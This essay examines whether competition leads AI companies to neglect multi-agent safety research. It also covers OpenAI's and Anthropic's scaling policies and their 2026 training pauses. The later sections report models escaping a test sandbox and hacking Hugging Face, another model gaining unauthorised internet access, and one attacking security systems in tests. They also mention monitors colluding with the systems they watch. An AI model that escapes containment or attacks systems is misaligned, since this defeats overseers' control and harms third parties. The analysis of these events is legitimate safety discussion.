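The count of zero understates what the companies did. DeepMind had released Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents behave towards one another, including whether they cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explain that their search could miss work like this because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website had no link to the paper, or the title lacked the right words.

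They cite four such works from the period they studied. Adding all four would bring multi-agent safety to 4 of the companies' 84 papers, or just under 5 per cent, and rank it fifth, ahead of power-seeking and honesty. This correction is generous because some of the four are about cooperation in general, and a wider search would probably have found more papers in the other categories too.

The definition of safe AI development also excludes technical work that supports AI governance, and work that makes society safer without changing AI systems. A paper by a company researcher on how rivals could check one another's safety promises would probably be excluded as governance. So would most economic models of AI races, many of which come from universities in any case. The count is a fair guide to how much these companies published on interacting systems, but a poor guide to how much anyone studied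 competition between developers.

Competition can also stop companies from publishing research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research makes AI more capable as well as safer, and that publishing it could help a company's competitors. Companies therefore have most reason to hide methods with a low or negative alignment tax, which are the methods that the competitiveness requirement favours. This bias affects the upper rows of the table more than the row for multi-agent safety, but it could affect that row too, because a company might not want to reveal how it gets its agents to work together.

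### Why a company might avoid the subject

Because so much research may be unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stand to gain from each kind. They looked at reputation, compliance with regulation, and whether the research makes products more useful.

Training on human feedback does well by these standards, since it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Research on power-seeking does less well, because an AI that manages a supply chain needs some of the same persistence and planning that make power-seeking dangerous. Systems that are safe by design may be less capable than others, at least initially. These three categories have 31, 3 and 2 papers respectively, as one would expect if companies preferred research on safety methods that don't reduce performance much.

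Honesty doesn't fit this pattern, because only three papers were about it even though customers would value an AI that reliably told the truth. Companies may be keeping such work to themselves, or the problem may be hard to make progress on. The researchers also judged the incentives themselves, and didn't consider the values of the people who run and work for the companies. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that companies choose research topics because of competition.

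Delaney and colleagues expected demand for useful products to encourage more research on multi-agent safety, since customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. But when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be harder to tell whom to hold responsible than when a single system causes one. Each company therefore has less reputation at stake, and regulators find it harder to write rules.

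Testing the systems together is also awkward because researchers from different companies would have to coordinate, and they might be reluctant to discuss trade secrets or might worry about antitrust law. Delaney and colleagues note that the law permits some cooperation in the public interest, such as setting standards. But rivalry can also discourage companies from studying how their systems interact.

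### Critch's forecast

In 2021, Critch thought that almost everyone working on existential risk from AI would choose alignment, and almost nobody would choose cooperation. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he described two groups of technical researchers with little overlap. One worried about existential risk. The other studied group behaviour that doesn't depend on which agents take part, such as alliances and the overuse of shared resources. The second group was large and growing, because multi-agent reinforcement learning had become popular, but most of its members were not concerned with human extinction.

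His main example of an overlap was a research agenda on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, and researchers from DeepMind. Critch pointed out that one of those researchers, Joel Leibo, was an expert on multi-agent learning but wasn't on DeepMind's safety team.

Arguing with Christiano in the comments, Critch predicted that for at least the next three to five years, researchers concerned with existential risk would continue to neglect multi/multi delegation, in which many people or organisations rely on many AI systems. One of his main reasons was that people like Christiano were sceptical of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended.

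He did not say how little research would count as neglect. If the threshold were 5 per cent, the forecast would fail if more than that share of technical papers by these researchers concerned multi/multi delegation before April 2024, three years after he made it. If the share first passed 5 per cent between then and April 2026, he was right about the three-year period but wrong about the five-year one. A later rise wouldn't count against him, because he said "at least".

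The count by Delaney and colleagues ends three months after the first of these dates. It gives a share of zero, or just under 5 per cent with the four additional works. Their category is broader than Critch's because it includes interactions among systems that all belong to one company. Critch and Krueger would class those as single/multi delegation if the company acted as one stakeholder. The share for multi/multi delegation alone was therefore probably smaller than the higher figure.

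Critch was right about the first three years for these three companies. But his forecast covered everyone who worked on existential risk, including people at universities and charities, where the share may have been higher. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research relevant to multi-agent safety, already existed. Its board included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Dafoe, who had by then moved to Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues took the board's membership as a sign that leading figures at the companies were more interested in the subject than their publications suggested.

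The result also doesn't show that Critch was right about why researchers avoided multi/multi delegation. Problems with many participants are harder to analyse than problems with one or two, so fewer people in any field work on them. Researchers might have avoided multi/multi delegation because of this difficulty, even if they had agreed with Critch about its importance.

### Teams and topics in 2025

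Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* provides some evidence for the later part of the forecast. It catalogues about 800 papers, posts and other links by topic. The reviewers ignored policy and strategy, used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They say they are specialists in almost none of the topics.

The 2025 edition of the review added a section on multi-agent work, which suggests there was enough of it to warrant one. The addition does not show how fast the subject had grown, because the reviewers attributed the new edition's greater length both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. They had spent only about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

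The catalogue also lists the safety teams at each large company. Anthropic's teams covered subjects including interpretability, model character and model welfare, while Google DeepMind's included teams for human oversight, interpretability and loss of control. The lists for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include no team named for interactions between AI systems. None of the 14 Google DeepMind publications in the catalogue mentions such interactions in its title.

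Google DeepMind had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team when Delaney and colleagues made their count, but it didn't describe its work in terms of safety. The people at the company who understood interaction between agents mostly worked in different teams from those who worried about catastrophe, a separation Critch had noticed in 2021.

AI control, which guards against harm from misaligned systems, also had no papers in the July 2024 count. By 2025, according to Arb Research, Anthropic had a control team, and Google DeepMind's loss-of-control team worked partly on control. A subject with no papers in the count could therefore become established within about a year.

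Several differences between the two subjects may explain why companies took up control. Control was new, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that used the term, whereas multi-agent learning was an old field with its own conferences and problems. Control also mostly concerns one developer and its own AI. A company can use it, without a competitor's help, to reduce the danger from its own models and to deploy systems that it could not otherwise trust.

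### Whom to count as a safety researcher

Estimates of staff depend even more on definitions than counts of papers do. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves well, and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning. But most of the 500 are on the teams that turn a pretrained model into a product, and they would do much of the same work even if they had no concern for safety.

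Suppose 30 people studied interactions between AI systems and 70 studied other safety problems, in addition to the 500 on product teams. The 30 would be 5 per cent of all safety researchers if the product teams counted, but 30 per cent if they didn't. A critic and a defender could use the same figures to reach opposite conclusions about whether the subject was neglected.

Safety research as a whole is small. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. Moving a few researchers from alignment to interaction would change these totals much less than hiring more safety researchers would.

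Arb Research also lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that language models may lead to AGI, that progress will be fairly smooth and that it will be hard for models to deceive people without practice. All of the assumptions concern the technology rather than the number of developers. The list is an outsider's summary of what hundreds of people believe, so some of those people may well have competitors in mind. But it suggests that a person can do this work, or explain it, without mentioning rivalry.

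### The last item on Anthropic's list

Unlike a count of papers, a research agenda includes reasons for its choices. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists problems that the company's Alignment Science team would like to see more work on. The main headings are evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, AI control, overseeing systems more capable than people, and resistance to deliberate attacks. Interaction between AI agents comes last, under "Miscellaneous", with unlearning.

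The position is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Team members each described problems they thought important, and someone then sorted the results. The team calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it isn't comprehensive and doesn't represent what Anthropic itself is working on. The team also explains that the last two subjects are promising but don't fit neatly under the other headings. The position does show that the team built its categories around one developer and its models, so a problem about many agents had no natural place among them.

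The team's argument for studying interaction is close to Critch's. The team expects transformative AI to arrive as many instances, possibly of different kinds, working on hard problems together. Even if every instance is aligned with human values, the group may fail because its members coordinate badly. The team compares this to familiar failures of human society and suggests similar remedies. People could restrict what agents may do in particular situations or reward them for considerate behaviour, and they might be able to learn good rules by observing how the agents behave.

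A small example shows why aligning each agent isn't enough. Suppose two companies' agents share a computer network, and each can use it moderately or flood it with requests. If both are moderate, each company gains 3. If one floods the network while the other is moderate, the first gains 4 and the second gains 1. If both flood it, each gains 2.

Each agent serves its owner best by flooding the network, whatever the other agent does. Two perfectly faithful agents therefore earn their owners 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had moderated. Lowering the alignment tax wouldn't help, because both agents already do what their owners want. Fining a company 2 for flooding would help, because flooding would then earn 2 instead of 4 against a moderate agent and 0 instead of 2 against a flooding one, making moderation better in both cases.

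### Where research on interaction begins

Anthropic's case for this research begins with poor coordination among agents and doesn't cover rival developers or the alignment tax. Delaney and colleagues describe the field similarly, in terms of failures to cooperate, unwanted collusion and harmful effects that no single system intended. Specialists in multi-agent risk use a similar division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. None of these descriptions starts from the alignment tax.

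The closest link is selection pressure, which specialists say makes such failures more likely. If customers and companies keep choosing the agents that win most often, they may end up with agents that are aggressive or deceptive towards other agents. Christiano's concern about competitiveness has the same basis, but he used it to decide how efficient an aligned system had to be, while researchers who study selection pressure ask what a whole population of agents will become.

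Some research on interaction has grown out of single-single alignment. Several plans for overseeing a powerful AI use a second AI to check its work, and they fail if the two collude. When discussing AI control, Anthropic's team warns that a monitor might cooperate with the system it is supposed to watch. Delaney and colleagues make the same point about debate. This research usually involves interaction among one company's models, so it provides little evidence about how the agents of competing companies would treat one another.

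Such work is difficult to classify. For example, Arb Research's list of Meta's publications includes *The Alignment Waltz*, whose subtitle describes jointly training agents to collaborate for safety. Going by the title, this could be counted as multi-agent safety or as a training method that happens to use more than one agent. Because there are only a handful of papers on multi-agent safety, a few such decisions could double or halve its share.

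### How small a share could be right

Even an accurate count would not show that researchers had made a mistake. If lowering the alignment tax would remove most of the danger, as Christiano believed, most safety researchers should be working on that, and it would be sensible for a small share to work on interaction. Delaney and colleagues say that their figures aren't enough to decide what to fund without also knowing, for example, how promising each kind of research is and whether it might do harm.

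In a simple model, each doubling of the number of researchers on a subject reduces the risk by a fixed amount, which differs between subjects. The best way to divide researchers is then in proportion to those amounts. Under this model, someone who defends giving interaction 5 per cent of researchers and alignment 95 per cent has to believe that doubling alignment research reduces the risk 19 times as much as doubling research on interaction.

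Someone who thinks interaction is less dangerous than misalignment, and technical research on it less likely to succeed, could accept a ratio like that. If interaction mattered a quarter as much and research on it were a fifth as productive, the ratio would be 20. But in this model the right share is never zero, because the first few researchers on a subject achieve the most. Delaney and colleagues give a similar reason for caution. They suggest that funders support approaches companies aren't already pursuing, so that the failure of one approach does less damage.

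Companies could also reasonably leave the subject to universities, where many people already study multi-agent learning. This works only if those researchers ask the questions that matter for catastrophic risk, and Critch complained in 2021 that they mostly did not. He also gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for its contribution to existential safety, so more papers in that field could leave the problems he cared about as neglected as before.

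The defence is weakest where AI agents differ from people. Christiano expected cooperation among well-aligned systems to resemble cooperation among humans, in which case economists and political scientists already know much of what is needed. Delaney and colleagues point to ways it might not. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, so an agent may have to deal with copies of itself. Agents might also be able to show one another their code, which could make their promises easier to believe. Human negotiators can't do either, so studying human institutions is not enough to learn how such agents will bargain.

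## What companies did when safety cost them time

Alignment researchers try to reduce the alignment tax partly because they expect companies to be unwilling to accept it. We can test that expectation against companies' rules and conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic have stated in writing how far they would hold back if a competitor did not, and in 2026 both delayed some of their work for safety.

This evidence can show whether researchers were right to assume that competition limits how much time companies will give up for safety, but not that the assumption shaped the researchers' methods. Christiano set out the competitiveness requirement in 2017, before any of these rules existed, and the people who wrote the rules and ordered the delays were running companies, not choosing between alignment methods such as amplification and debate.

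### A promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

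A company that kept this promise would give up any chance of being first, which is a greater sacrifice than accepting a delay. But OpenAI promised to do this only for a competitor it trusted, and the charter doesn't include a test for deciding which projects qualify. If a careless project had taken the lead, OpenAI would have been free to keep racing. The charter also commits the company to staying at the forefront of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

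OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with a cap on what shareholders could earn, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the clause (Euronews, 2026). That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. Someone who wants many people to control AI has less reason to promise to unite behind one project. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

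### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for AI that could cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

The rules allow for a competitor that releases such a model without comparable safeguards. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has the shorter wording "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the competitor had done this. It would also have to meet three conditions:

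- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It would stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly lowering their safety standards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But a company without the rule could lower its standards first, and the least careful developer would then determine how far OpenAI was allowed to lower its own.

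The clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that one more release adds to the risk that already exists. If criminals can plan an attack with a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by making its own model refuse. This reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a misaligned OpenAI model would be a new danger whatever its competitors had released. Their carelessness would be no reason to watch it less closely. The clause does not separate the two cases, although an honest assessment of overall risk should.

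Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' releases, and any public evidence of their safeguards, when deciding whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient.

### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Anthropic calls its equivalent rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

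Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic executive, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

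Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule because of competition it expected, not because it had already lost its position by pausing.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It covers four levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on two of them: the ability to help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the opportunity to sabotage important work.

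It is less confident about AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and risk reports that outsiders review. It expects to lead the industry in such precautions, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

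An agreement among competitors could also lower the alignment tax by making some precautions less demanding. Anthropic recommends protecting models against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

In an appendix, Anthropic lists commitments that depend on competitors. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

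| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
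| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The first commitment makes a company rule of the first step in the reply to the neglect charge, that a developer with a secure lead can take its time. But the rule applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would seldom have such evidence, because a leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks.

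In its commitment about better safeguards, Anthropic promised to try to match a precaution that a competitor has shown to work, but only if the burden is no greater than it was for the competitor. Precautions could spread this way without a treaty, but burdensome ones might not, which is a reason to keep reducing the alignment tax.

People disagreed about how much the policy had changed. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". One defence is that earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But to avoid a pause under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to rewrite it publicly, which the new policy does not require.

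In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did not require it to. The version that took effect in July keeps the passage on collective action and the appendix on competitors.

Neither company promises in these documents to slow down when a competitor is careless. This supports the claim that competition limits how large an alignment tax a company will accept. But a company that simply wanted to move fast might also blame its competitors. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead counts against this explanation, because a merely impatient company would have no reason to make that promise. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic gives up little by making the promise if it rarely has to keep it.

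### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required.

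On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other projects that did not yet meet its new security standards. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so some of the delay fell more heavily on capabilities research.

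The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The second stoppage followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

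Anthropic also delayed some of its work for safety. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

| What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
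| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from the September incident |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

Both companies announced these as their own measures, and in its 18 August statement OpenAI did not make its measures conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about as long as the best score on Epoch's index takes to rise by one point. This is only a rough guide to what the company lost, because other research continued during the pauses and some projects stopped for longer.

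The company may have lost more time on GPT-6.1 Astra. Its release was planned for October but had still not happened by 18 November, making it about two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on the intended day.

OpenAI's new monitoring also took computing power, which the company estimated at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the activity being monitored. By Leike's measure, this resembles a performance tax of 20 per cent, twice the level he thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But OpenAI gave this figure for training and testing, where no customer can switch to a cheaper product.

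Safety measures also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. Much of this burden comes from preventing misuse and break-ins, so not all of it is an alignment tax in the strict sense.

Part of the pause did go towards alignment, however. OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and applied its main alignment methods at more stages. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so the pause itself may have contributed little.

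### Why a company might pay alone

The pauses show that companies will accept some delay despite competition. They tell us less about how much delay a company would accept to prevent a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. After the July incident, OpenAI knew that its isolation measures could fail. Another escape might have brought lawsuits, stricter regulation or lost customers, pressures that Askell and colleagues had identified in 2019.

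OpenAI also had to consider its staff and investors. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, and investors might worry about a late product, but also about a company whose models attack other businesses.

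The decision of 7 August is better evidence of willingness to give up time for safety before something goes wrong. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI acted on the results of its own tests, under a requirement it had written before it had any model at the Critical level. But the decision came only a few weeks after the incident, when OpenAI was already under scrutiny.

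In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says that projects will stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new standards. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist (spelled "Jakob" in the article), speaks of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. A company can therefore stop work over its own models' behavior while still hurrying to prepare for what it expects from others.

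The companies' conduct also shows that their written rules are an incomplete guide to what they will do. Six months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it disclosed that it had paused some of its training. Such rules set a minimum, and a company may do more when it fears an accident or a scandal. But outsiders can't rely on that extra caution as they could on a promise.

### Whether a competitor gained

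A few days before OpenAI announced its first pause, its closest competitor, Anthropic, argued in a 186-page report that the safeguards it described made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Axios wrote that the two companies might end up on different release schedules, but noted that neither was stopping altogether.

Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, during OpenAI's second stoppage. The stoppage can't explain the release, because Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on the model before the incident on 20 September. Anthropic may still have gained from OpenAI's caution, which is what a company fears when it pauses alone. To find out, we would need to know when OpenAI's next models would otherwise have appeared and how many customers changed supplier while waiting for them.

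Anthropic's delays make the comparison even harder. If two competitors both stop for several weeks, even without agreeing to, each loses less ground than it would by stopping alone, and perhaps none. The events of 2026 are therefore a mild test of what happens to a company that delays alone, because its competitors were having the same kind of accident. Axios noted that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents.

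### Proposals to slow down together

In July, the leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios called "pacing" a milder term than pausing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. She said pacing did not mean a fixed delay. Freedman expected the length of these efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify their own models' alignment.

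Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei left slowing down, which would be a much bigger sacrifice, for companies and countries to arrange together.

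Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Independent evaluators at every company could supply some of this evidence. They would also make it harder for a company to secretly break an agreement to slow down.

On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that its terms concern internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train its models or obliges the others to stop when one does, so a company that paused after signing would still lose time while the others could continue.

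Safety measures were still delaying OpenAI in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, the company said its releases were slower because it was pacing its development, pausing some internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research project's models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. If this lets OpenAI halt one dangerous project instead of suspending all its most advanced training for 11 days, the next pause will delay its work less, and OpenAI will depend less on its competitors' restraint to avoid falling behind.
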